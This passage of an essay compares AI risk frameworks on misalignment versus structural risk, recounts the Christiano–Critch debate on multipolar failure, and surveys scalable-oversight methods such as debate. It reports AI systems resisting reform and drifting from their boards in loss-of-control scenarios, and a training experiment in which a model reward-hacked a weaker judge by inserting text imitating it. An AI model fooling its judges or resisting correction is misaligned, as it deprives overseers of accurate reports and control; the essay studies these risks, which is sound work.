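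Shah and colleagues state that their risk areas are "not a categorization", because they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The police system can fit two areas at once, because the case is structural as well as misaligned if the city would replace an honest system with one that suppresses reports. For mixtures like this, the paper recommends at least using the safeguards from each area involved. Part I therefore fits most reasonably under both misalignment and structural risk, though the paper doesn't discuss the story.

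A later section of the paper describes structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and that build up slowly enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. Its examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, surveillance that makes dictatorships more stable, and deniable attacks that upset the balance between military attack and defence. It also includes AI systems taking over more and more political and economic responsibilities until humanity gradually loses control. For this last example, Shah and colleagues cite the gradual disempowerment paper and a 2021 work by Critch, presumably his post on the production web. They also expect most failures of "multi-multi alignment" (many AI systems serving many people) to be primarily structural.

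The two descriptions can lead to different classifications. Critch's fastest version of the production web is far advanced by its second year. Changing one company wouldn't help, so it passes the counterfactual test as easily as the slower versions, but it is much less clear that people would have plenty of time to respond.

The paper excludes structural risks from its scope. Shah and colleagues explain that each one often needs its own solution, and that AI developers are poorly placed to provide it because it may require new norms or institutions. The exclusion reflects what one company's technical plan can cover and doesn't imply that structural risks are small. Shah and colleagues also think alignment research would help with these risks. For instance, a regulator might want to ban AI systems from manipulating customers, but such a vague rule is useful only if developers know how to train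 a system to follow it.

The areas also differ in what an inspector would have to examine. According to the paper, examining a model is enough to assess whether it is misaligned on particular inputs, but the other areas require looking at how people use it. An inspector of the police system could find the flawed objective but wouldn't learn why the city keeps buying such systems. In the production web, the inspector might approve each company's software while the companies together used up the drinking water.

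### Active and passive loss of control

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 independent experts wrote to inform governments, divides AI risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A malfunction is a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. Systemic risks come from the way AI changes people's behaviour, organizations or society, rather than directly from what AI systems can do.

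The report divides loss of control between two of these categories. Active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's attempts to control them, has its own section under malfunctions. Passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control, appears in that section only in a footnote. The footnote refers readers to the systemic-risk section on human autonomy for a partial discussion of similar scenarios.

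Most of the evidence in that section is about individuals. In one clinical study, for example, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. According to the report, the possibility that such losses could accumulate across economic and political systems is highly speculative, and nobody has a good way to measure it. Even if it happened, it would be only part of gradual disempowerment, because people can also lose their leverage while their judgement stays intact.

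Part I spans more than one category. The report's discussion of malfunctions describes "goal misspecification", in which a system's goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, as a way for models to become misaligned. But once society depends on systems it can't steer, the story looks more like passive loss of control. When those systems start to resist reform, it becomes active loss of control and belongs under malfunctions again.

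The production web fits better under systemic risks, because its software raises production much as the companies wanted. Someone could still call the software misaligned, since in the report "misalignment" can mean a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as an outcome in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. This definition covers both passive loss, where people give up control, and active loss, where AI systems undermine it. Citing Kulveit and colleagues, it describes one route in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

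The Singapore document therefore treats the gradual disempowerment paper as a reason to study loss of control, while DeepMind treats it as an example of structural risk, which is out of scope. Both placements are reasonable, since the Singapore document classifies risks by their outcome and DeepMind classifies them by who could prevent them. Classifying the scenario as loss of control makes it harder to overlook, but could also lead researchers to use the wrong tests. The Singapore document recommends studying how often, and why, AI systems use their ability to undermine control, which would reveal little about a bank that replaces its staff with obedient AI systems.

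*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two placements. It uses the term "gradual loss of control" but attributes the risk to many agents and to structural weaknesses in society. It traces a path, based on gradual disempowerment, in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. According to the paper, this risk will likely be difficult to manage at its source because people want capable AI for good reasons. It recommends acting later on the path, by managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met.

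A basic income suits the path better than it suits the original scenario. It would interrupt the path before its last step, but it wouldn't restore the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

### "Systemic risk" in European law

In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic risk" has a different legal meaning, tied to a model's high-impact capabilities. A powerful model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon may therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, while the International AI Safety Report discusses the same danger under "malicious use".

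Conversely, a production web formed by thousands of companies using modest, specialized programs would be a systemic risk in the report's sense, even if none of the programs posed one under the Act. A company that correctly says its model poses no systemic risk under European law has therefore said very little about whether the model could contribute to a proxy-optimizing AI economy.

### Sorting by cause and responsibility

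*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It puts proxy gaming, in which a system exploits a flawed measure, under rogue AIs, along with power-seeking and deception. Competition that pushes companies and armies to hand decisions over to AI falls under AI races.

This classification separates two parts of the same economy. Part I probably belongs under rogue AIs because its systems exploit flawed measures, although "rogue" is an odd word for a police system that does what its reward encourages. The production web and gradual disempowerment fit better under AI races. The proposed remedies for rogue AIs include research on making proxies harder to exploit, while those for races include regulation and international coordination. A city that considered only the rogue AI category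 might improve its crime measure without asking why its suppliers had profited from the old one.

*Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2023) distinguishes agential risks, which come from the goals and behaviour of AI systems, from structural risks, which come from AI's interaction with the society around it. Under this distinction, Part I would be mainly agential and the other two cases mainly structural.

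*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives similar results. It classifies risks by whether primary responsibility lies with people who misuse AI, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or interactions that produce a threat no single actor intended. It rates severity separately from cause, and accepts that systemic pressures can amplify the failures of individual systems. This amplification describes Part I fairly well, because competition there keeps flawed systems in use.

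The MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of published AI risks, classifies each risk by who causes it, when it emerges and whether anyone intends the outcome, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. These criteria barely separate the three cases. All three emerge after companies and governments start using the systems, and nobody intends the outcome. The cause is also unclear, because AI systems carry out the harmful actions but people chose to deploy them.

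### The placements compared

In the table, (A) marks a placement that the framework's authors make themselves, and (I) marks an inference from their definitions.

| Framework | Sorts by | Part I | Production web | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Which safeguards would help | Misalignment and structural (I) | Structural (probably A) | Structural (A) |
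| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Whether harm comes from malicious users, failing systems or changes in society | Malfunction and systemic (I) | Systemic (I) | Systemic, as passive loss of control (I) |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Outcome | Loss of control (I) | Loss of control (I) | Loss of control (A) |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Characteristics of the risk and its path to harm | Gradual loss of control (I) | Gradual loss of control (I) | Gradual loss of control (A) |
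| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cause | Rogue AIs (I) | AI races (I) | AI races (I) |
| Kilian and colleagues | Whether the risk comes from AI systems or their interaction with society | Agential (I) | Structural (I) | Structural (I) |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Primary responsibility | Misalignment, amplified by systemic pressures (I) | Systemic (I) | Systemic (I) |
| Critch and Russell | Accountability, then what the creators expected and intended | Diffusion of responsibility (I) | Diffusion of responsibility (A) | Diffusion of responsibility (I) |
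| MIT AI Risk Repository | Who causes the risk, when, and whether they intend it | AI, after deployment, unintended (I) | AI or people, after deployment, unintended (I) | AI or people, after deployment, unintended (I) |

The frameworks differ most on Part I, partly because some trace the cause further back than others. The police case counts as misalignment under a framework that stops at the developers' reward, and as a structural problem under one that continues to the mayor's election campaign.

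The number of actors depends on how much of a scenario one considers. If one city uses one faulty system, the developer is identifiable and could be held accountable under Critch and Russell's scheme. If hundreds of suppliers sell such systems across a country, there may be no unified group to hold accountable. The scheme would then classify the country's case as diffusion of responsibility but might classify the city's case differently, even though the software is identical.

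If cases are classified by their remedy, the classification depends on who is doing it. An AI developer can change how it trains a system but can't do much about elections, so it has good reason to treat the police case as misalignment. A government can change how police budgets depend on crime figures, so it may find it more useful to call the same case structural. This disagreement does no harm as long as each remembers that the part of the problem the other can fix still needs attention.

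### Krueger's objection to "accident"

Classifying these scenarios by intent is also difficult, because people can foresee a harm without wanting it. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticized dividing existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. Krueger argued that calling a catastrophe an accident makes it sound unpredictable and absolves people who should have known better, and in some cases almost certainly did.

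In the earlier example of an economy without human staff, the hospital owners know that their closures make patients wait longer. "Misuse" seems wrong because they don't want patients to suffer, but "accident" hardly fits either, because they could see the suffering in their own figures.

Several readers thought Krueger was reading too much into the word "accident". Engineers use it for failures that somebody should have prevented, and the official commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Another reader, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep a way to say that the people who switched on a deadly AI system didn't want it to kill anyone. He said newcomers often assume that warnings about AI are about villains, even after being told otherwise many times.

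Rohin Shah, who later led DeepMind's 2025 paper, thought "structural" was more likely than "accident" to excuse people. When a product fails, as with Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, people call it an accident and still blame the company. "Structural" suggested to him that no particular person or organization did anything wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that avoiding the structural framing would lead people to think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives will push them to be less careful.

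DeepMind's four risk areas don't include "accident", but they only partly avoid the problem. DeepMind's paper counts an AI system as misaligned if, against its developer's intent, it causes harm that it could in principle have predicted. The paper applies a looser standard to people, since its later description of structural risk covers any harm that no human *intends*, including harm that humans expected. If an AI manager closed the hospitals against its developer's wishes, knowing what would happen to patients, that would be misalignment, but if the owners closed them with the same knowledge, it could count as a structural risk.

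Critch and Russell's taxonomy has a category for the owners' behaviour, "willful indifference", which covers creators of AI who knowingly allow widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit. The production web falls outside this category because no unified group is accountable for it. Even so, each company in the web could know where the automation was leading, and could also be right that stopping on its own would change almost nothing.

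## Whether aligning every AI system would prevent the outcome

If one company in the production web stopped automating, its competitors would take its orders and people would still run out of water. The outcome might be different if every AI system in the story were trying to do what its principal wants. Christiano and Critch argued about this in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. If aligning all the systems would have saved everyone, "misalignment" is a fair label for the story, even though aligning only one would not have prevented the outcome.

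One reader remarked that if AI causes a catastrophe, at least some of the AI must have been misaligned in some sense. In that sense, aligning every system would prevent the catastrophe by definition, so the test can't help anyone choose a label. The test is informative only if "aligned" means intent aligned with a particular principal, because a world full of such systems could still end in catastrophe.

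### Where would an aligned company go wrong?

Christiano accepted that competition would make the companies automate, trade with each other and produce as much as they could. An aligned company would do the same, but he asked when it would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. People already compete, save and invest, and most of what they make eventually goes towards something people want. If drinking water ran short, an aligned company should work as hard to secure water for its owners as it does to secure electricity for its factories. Its automated chief executive could have explained the danger to the board long before the shortage.

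Critch replied that the board would have told the chief executive to stop consulting it. In this scenario, regular meetings at first keep the company's decisions close to what the board wants, but they also slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The chief executive might warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to carry on anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but they never reach an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law.

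Critch considered this chief executive highly aligned because it follows the board's instructions, but Christiano considered it a central example of misalignment because it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants.

Critch and Christiano were partly using the word "alignment" differently. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding a high degree up to perfection, because small losses multiply. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what people care about, almost nothing would be left. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees. But the losses multiply this way only if nobody notices and repairs them, and a system trying to help would look for them.

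Another reader thought the disagreement might depend on how much work a check-in takes. If a few people can do one in a couple of days, the chief executive starts out only slightly misaligned, and most of the damage comes from the board's impatience. If a check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

By the end of the thread, Critch and Christiano were closer than they had first seemed. Critch wrote that "failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", and that solving it requires being good at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano thought they broadly agreed, but he saw better coordination as one of several things that would make aligned systems more likely. Critch still put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. Carl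 Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment of each system with its user would remove most of the risk. Critch and Shulman were both giving personal estimates that were not based on a model.

### One principal or many

Critch had already worked on this problem with David Krueger. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguished four kinds of delegation, naming the number of people first and the number of AI systems second. Suppose ten farmers draw on the same underground water:

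- **Single/single:** one farmer has one AI system that runs the farm.
- **Single/multi:** one farmer has separate systems for pumping, planting and sales.
- **Multi/single:** all ten farmers share one system that controls every pump.
- **Multi/multi:** each of the ten farmers has a separate system.

A system that serves one farmer is aligned if it tries to pump water as that farmer wishes. Ten farmers could each have an aligned system and still empty their shared water supply. If they all use one system instead, it has no single set of wishes to follow, and someone has to decide who gets less in a dry year.

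Critch and Krueger let an institution count as one person if it is unified enough for an AI system to treat it as one. They don't specify how unified that is, but the city that buys the police system isn't unified enough, since its mayor and its residents want different things.

They also doubt that a powerful system would serve a single principal for long. Outsiders would want some control, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could sell copies for profit, and rivals would try to build their own. Methods for aligning one system with one person would therefore soon have to work in a world of many people and many systems.

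Ordinary diplomacy might or might not prevent the outcome. Governments agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But in the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs belonging to competing owners interacted with dramatic results. Critch and Krueger use both examples, decline to predict which is the better guide, and recommend preparing for the worse one. In Christiano's 2021 story, the world starts changing faster than people can follow within about three years, so a response that took 14 years would come far too late.

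### The alignment argument

The case for expecting alignment to be enough has three premises:

1. Principals want to stay alive and keep their influence.
2. Aligned AI systems would warn them of a coming disaster and bargain on their behalf to avoid it.
3. The alignment tax is small, so principals who act on the warning don't lose out to those who ignore it.

If all three are true, principals could avoid the disaster, and they would have every reason to.

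Most human principals want to keep their influence, but this is less clearly true of companies. One commenter on Critch's post pointed out that a higher share price can leave a shareholder worse off, because the company might raise it by poisoning the town where they live or destroying a rival in which they also own shares. An AI system aligned with the company would go ahead, while one aligned with the shareholder might object. A defender of the alignment argument conceded that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI system with, say, a non-profit's mission. But people with their own AI advisers could ask in advance how such an arrangement would affect them.

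That reply requires people to have such advisers. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader was unsure whether people who doubt that alignment is enough worry more that many people would never get an AI system aligned with them, even if aligning it cost nothing, or that having one wouldn't be enough. Another commenter compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human advocates, but the important decisions are made in the city, where other humans want to expand and even a perfectly loyal advocate could have nothing to bargain with.

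Critics of Kulveit and colleagues have pointed out that shareholders are much safer. But the first premise is about principals, so the argument shows at most that the people AI systems work for would keep control. It doesn't show that most people would be among them.

**Aligned systems would warn and bargain.** This premise is most convincing when the disaster would kill the principals themselves and only a few of them have to agree. In 2021, Shulman put the combined economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. These powers have invaded small countries over much less than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Shulman expected that if truthful advisers told leaders that unregulated competition would kill them, the leaders would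 slow down and force companies to do the same. He thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks anyway.

Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war and contrasted it with climate policy. The contrast suggests that the premise is weaker when the harm is slow, falls mostly on other people, and can be prevented only if hundreds of parties cooperate. In such cases, an accurate warning may not change much.

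An aligned system can also be bad at bargaining, as Christiano agreed. One commenter imagined military AI systems that honestly believe in a strategy of automatic retaliation and persuade their leaders to adopt it. Something triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that couldn't forecast the result. The commenter answered that leaders might assume the systems were good at this too, having seen them outperform people at many other things.

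Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that people could ask aligned systems to design successors that cooperate better. This might well work, but another reader observed that it wouldn't if these systems were specifically bad at bargaining.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a fallback for leaders who can't agree in time. They could wait in a bunker while economic or military competition continues outside, then take control of whatever resources their AI delegates had won. If this worked, it would refute the claim that everyone loses power, but it wouldn't help people without a bunker.

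**The alignment tax is small.** Christiano considered an economy in which the average person saves 99% of their income and one person saves only 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (A simple model in which wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving gives a smaller loss, of about a third.) Humanity as a whole could therefore spend enough to live well and barely fall behind. This doesn't hold for a person with few savings, because 5% of a small income won't buy food.

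Critch agreed that keeping people alive would take few resources in the long run, but worried about the early stages. In Critch's example, two countries want to preserve human values. A business culture focused only on efficiency takes hold in one and makes it more productive, so the other adopts the same culture. Christiano asked why that culture would get ahead in the first place, since people who care about human flourishing can invest for growth too. Critch replied that the easiest way for them to invest would be to back or copy the efficient businesses, which explains how a lead could grow but doesn't answer Christiano's question about how it begins.

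Critch's story about the board meetings gives a better explanation. In it, the company loses time by asking people what they want, which can be slow even if giving it to them is easy. The tax would be small if an AI system could predict most of the board's answers, and large if it had to keep asking. A system that understands its principal well can ask less often, so progress on alignment should itself reduce the tax.

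David Duvenaud also expects that even a well-coordinated civilization would have to police competitive agents that would otherwise consume its surplus, much as a body uses resources to fight cancer. Alignment wouldn't remove this burden, since some of those agents could be perfectly obedient to ruthless owners.

Supposing that *every* system is aligned also makes the third premise easier to defend. In practice, aligned systems may have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. Kosoy suspected that they would lose some performance in doing so and would need a significant head start. Shulman added that competition is the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

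### The structural argument

The opposing case has four premises:

1. An aligned AI system does what is best for its own principal, given what everyone else is doing.
2. Some of these actions harm other people, and the principal bears only a small part of the harm.
3. When many principals act this way, each loses more from the others' actions than it gains from its own.
4. No principal can prevent this alone, and no agreement or law binds them all.

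It follows that AI systems can serve every principal perfectly and leave all of them worse off.

Critch and Krueger's thought experiment supports the view that aligning every AI system might not prevent the outcome. Suppose that ten years from now half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. These people have no alignment problem, because they are acting for themselves. They might make rapid progress in science and diplomacy, but they could also quickly wreck the environment if the industries that sped up most were the dirtiest, and some people might use their advantage to seize power. Well-aligned AI would similarly make everyone better able to pursue the aims they already have.

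The first premise isn't always true. A farmer who cares about the neighbours will want a pumping system that takes them into account, and an aligned system would do so. A system also doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to avoid the trap, though being mostly aligned may not be enough. One reader of Critch's post imagined two AI systems that each give 90% of the weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and that are trained to settle into strategies neither could improve on by changing course alone. If the only such outcome is ruthless competition, they could make the Earth uninhabitable. But the same reader noted that a system that plans by predicting what people would approve of wouldn't behave this way unless it expected them to approve.

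Supporters of the alignment argument mainly dispute the fourth premise, arguing that capable AI systems could negotiate the missing agreement and help enforce it. In one published scenario, the United States and China jointly build an AI system mainly to enforce a treaty between them. Ten farmers could probably agree about their pumps too, but agreement would be much harder for a million pump owners in several countries, especially if some could pump in secret.

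An agreement among principals also protects only the principals, so better bargaining removes the harm they do to each other but can increase the harm they do to everyone else. The ten farmers' AI systems might negotiate a deal that divides all the water among the farmers and leaves none for a village downstream. The villagers would then be worse off than if the farmers had wasted time quarrelling.

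### Fixing one system, fixing all of them, changing the rules

To test whether an outcome is misalignment or structural risk, we can imagine aligning one AI system, aligning every AI system, or leaving the systems alone and changing the rules their principals work under. DeepMind's criterion for structural risk is based on changing one person or one system, so it leaves out the case of aligning every system.

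Suppose fifty suppliers each train hospital software on the same misleading waiting times, and a million copies learn to delay adding patients to the official list. As with the police system, correcting one copy or one supplier's software would change little, so the case is structural by DeepMind's criterion. But the harm would end if every copy worked to get patients treated.

If one supplier had sold all million copies, the answer would depend on whether we count them as a million systems or one. Critch and Krueger observe that it can be useful to view the same AI either as a collection of interacting systems or as one composite system. A fault shared by a million systems looks like a structural problem, but if we treat the copies as installations of one system, it needs only one software update.

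Such a fault can also be hard to see. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when similar agents fail together, they reach the same conclusion with high confidence, which looks to a human operator like successful agreement. A health ministry that compared its hospitals would find nothing unusual, because they would all be making the same mistake.

The table applies the three repairs to the imagined hospital economies and to the ten-firm game after every firm has dropped human review and lost 2. It leaves out the baseline economy because it has no lasting fault to repair.

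| Case | Align one system | Align every system | Change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms, where AI systems with wrong goals cause the loss | Each firm loses 1.5 instead of 2 | Each firm gains 3 | Compulsory review brings each firm back to 0 |
| Ten firms, where the loss arises because nobody can explain decisions | No change | No change, unless the systems negotiate a binding contract | Compulsory review brings each firm back to 0 |
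| Mismeasured economy | One hospital reports honestly and looks worse than the others | Managers stop hiding patients, if their principals want patients treated | Audits reveal the delays, until managers find another trick |
| Unstaffed economy | No change, because it is already aligned | No change, because they are all already aligned | A right to block closures keeps hospitals open |
| Mismeasured and unstaffed economy | One hospital's owners learn the truth | All the owners learn the truth but can still close hospitals | People can block closures but don't know which ones do most harm |

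Even if wrong goals caused only part of the ten firms' loss, aligning every system would leave the firms better off than compulsory review if it removed more than 40% of that loss. This comparison leaves out customers and anyone else outside the game. In the second version of the game, a binding contract would itself change the rules.

In the mismeasured economy, if a minister only wanted good figures before an election, even aligned managers would produce them while patients kept waiting.

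The last economy needs both repairs because, in the earlier illustration, making only one of them left at least four times as many harmful decisions in force as in the baseline economy.

These comparisons can mislead if one repair is more realistic than the other. Almost any harm would disappear under *some* rule, such as a ban on AI that everyone obeyed, but nobody knows how to achieve that or how to align every AI system. The way to achieve a repair can also differ in kind from the cause of the harm. Fixing all million copies of the hospital software would end the harm, but it might take a law to make fifty suppliers do it.

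Rules can sometimes restrain flawed systems. One reader of Critch's post described constant vigilance, in which people reduce competitive pressure and closely monitor systems that pursue slightly wrong measures. Christiano's 2021 story is a warning about relying on this, because its patches work for a while and then fail.

### Where each argument is stronger

Christiano has the better case about the production web as Critch wrote it. In the story, the companies' objectives are tuned to productive business practices, and Critch accepted in the discussion that this made the companies imperfectly aligned. Companies that really tried to serve their owners would be unlikely to let those owners die of thirst. Even if the companies couldn't agree to slow down, they could tell their owners why.

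The structural argument is stronger for the unstaffed economy, because its AI managers already do what the owners want. It is also stronger wherever the victims have no AI system working for them and nothing to bargain with.

The hard cases lie between these, where harm builds up slowly and many principals each contribute a little. People who accept both arguments can still disagree about these cases because they expect aligned AI to be good at different things. If it turns out to be excellent at forecasting and bargaining, many traps that people have failed to escape might become easy to escape. If it is much better at running companies than at diplomacy, the traps could get worse before anyone finds a way out.

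Christiano told AXRP that AI could compress centuries of change into a few years, and that those changes might include a destructive nuclear war. It would look to people as though AI had caused the war, while the AI systems would see it as one of many coordination problems that came up over what felt like generations. He compared this to blaming nuclear war on the industrial revolution, which he thought would be reasonable. But he treats such risks as separate from alignment, so he doesn't claim that aligned AI would prevent every later disaster.

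A more recent argument is that competition could undo alignment after people achieve it. In the debate over gradual disempowerment, one critic imagined an aligned system telling its owner that it can build a successor with a competitive advantage but only a 90% chance of being aligned. The system is honest about the risk, but the owner might accept because rivals are getting the same offer. If owners accepted ten such offers in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35%, assuming independent risks. Someone on the other side of the debate expected the danger to be more like a one-time loss, because successors that turned out well would be better at aligning the next generation. If so, most of the risk is in the first few handovers, which companies would also have to make in the greatest hurry.

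## Scalable oversight as the remedy for outer misalignment

Each time a company hands its work to a more capable AI system, someone has to judge whether the new system does the work well. If the judge can't tell good work from work that merely looks good, training rewards both, and the system may learn whichever is easier. This is outer misalignment, and the natural remedy is to improve the judging. Scalable oversight covers methods that use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

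Shah and colleagues call scalable oversight "amplified oversight" and propose it to address specification gaming. They want feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of a system's reasons for an output and had as long as they needed to reflect. They leave goal misgeneralization to other methods.

Suppose an AI system runs a furniture company. It reports a quarterly profit of $12 million, and a human director has one afternoon to accept or reject the report. The developers train the system on the director's decisions, so every false report the director accepts teaches the system to write more of them.

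### How the methods work

In amplification, the director splits up a question they can't answer alone. To find out whether the profit is real, they ask AI assistants whether the goods left the warehouse and whether the customers paid, then combine the answers. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly and use that model as the assistant for harder questions.

Recursive reward modelling uses human ratings to train helper models, each of which helps people rate the next. For example, people first rate how well a model matches invoices to deliveries, which they can check themselves. With its help, they rate a warehouse auditor, and then they use both to rate the system that writes the report. Someone has to choose suitable tasks for the helpers, and a mistake in the invoice model can spread to everything that depends on it.

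AI-written critiques are simpler to set up. A second AI system reads the report and points out that $3 million of the profit comes from a wholesaler who may be able to return the furniture. The director can then read one contract instead of ten thousand entries. In experiments in 2022 and 2024, such critiques helped people catch more errors in summaries and computer code, though the AI critics sometimes invented problems.

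Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives the other side a chance to answer. At the furniture company it might go like this:

1. One AI reviewer defends the report, and an opposing reviewer attacks the $3 million sale.
2. The defender produces the signed contract.
3. The critic points to a clause that lets the wholesaler return everything within 90 days.
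4. The defender answers that the wholesaler gave up this right in a letter.
5. The critic says the letter doesn't exist. The director asks for it, receives nothing and rejects the report.

Developers reward whichever reviewer convinces the director. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, both reviewers should learn that honesty wins, and the director only has to settle the last and narrowest question.

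Weak-to-strong training leaves the director's judgment as it is. Developers train a strong model on the director's imperfect verdicts and hope it learns what the director was trying to judge, without copying the mistakes. This seems more likely to work if the mistakes are random. If the director always misses return clauses, the strong model could easily learn to miss them too.

### Lies that neither reviewer can find

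A dishonest defender can split a false claim into so many difficult parts that nobody can find the faulty one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The furniture company might calculate its profit from 5,000 internal transfers, one of which is wrong. The critic may be sure the total is impossible but not know which transfer to challenge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing the critic's job to estimating how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The defender must then identify a wrong estimate, which a defender who doesn't know where the flaw is can't do reliably. But an honest defender also loses if small changes in the estimates would overturn the conclusion. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem.

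*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol, in which the critic can either challenge one part of the argument or object that the whole argument is too fragile. Suppose the company has 90 shops, and the report claims that most of them made money. The defender says that 60 did. If the report is wrong, at most 45 did, so at least 15 of those 60 claims are false. A critic who picks one of the 60 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim, and checking ten would expose at least one about 96% of the time. If the defender says that only 46 shops made money, a single false claim would overturn the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 46 to find it. In that case, the critic can win by pointing out that the argument is too fragile.

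The savings grow when the parts have parts of their own. With 99 parts at each of three levels, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If the critic has a one-in-four chance of success at each level, about 190 runs are enough to catch a lie 95% of the time, and a person judges only one claim per run. Li and colleagues proved that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and that no protocol can do fundamentally better without assuming something about how people judge.

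Debate could in principle require very little human effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can settle a dispute over a calculation with a billion elementary steps by reading about 33 bits of the record. This result assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never misreads a bit. A director deciding whether a contract is misleading has a much less exact task, so the practical value of these proofs depends partly on how well real judges answer the narrow questions put to them.

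### Tests with real judges

Early results were encouraging but modest. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) found that people chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone or people without it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) test debate more directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

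Guessing would have scored 50%, so debate mostly made up for a low starting score, and more than four in ten people still chose wrongly. Groups using weighted votes did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. A company might therefore be wiser to ask several directors than one, though discussion can lead people to abandon correct answers. In panels of similar judges, members of a correct minority gave up their answers more often than members of an incorrect minority did, while the reverse was true in more varied panels.

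Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a different experiment, on disputed claims about COVID-19, in which AI judges that imitated particular people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. If AI judges pull further ahead on such questions, companies and governments will be tempted to stop using human judges.

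Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of model and judge, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. The critics in those pairings were no better than the judges at recognizing errors, and the judges tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. A single critique helped almost as much as a full debate. There were only five pairings, so this explanation of when critics help is tentative. Still, before paying for an AI reviewer, a company could test whether the reviewer recognizes errors better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the reviewer's criticism.

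### Training with an opponent

All these experiments used debate to judge finished work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model, which is closer to a remedy for outer misalignment. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answers. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

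Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting text that imitated the judge or an opposing reviewer, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a company without an answer key can't tell when to stop training and needs a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if training runs too long.

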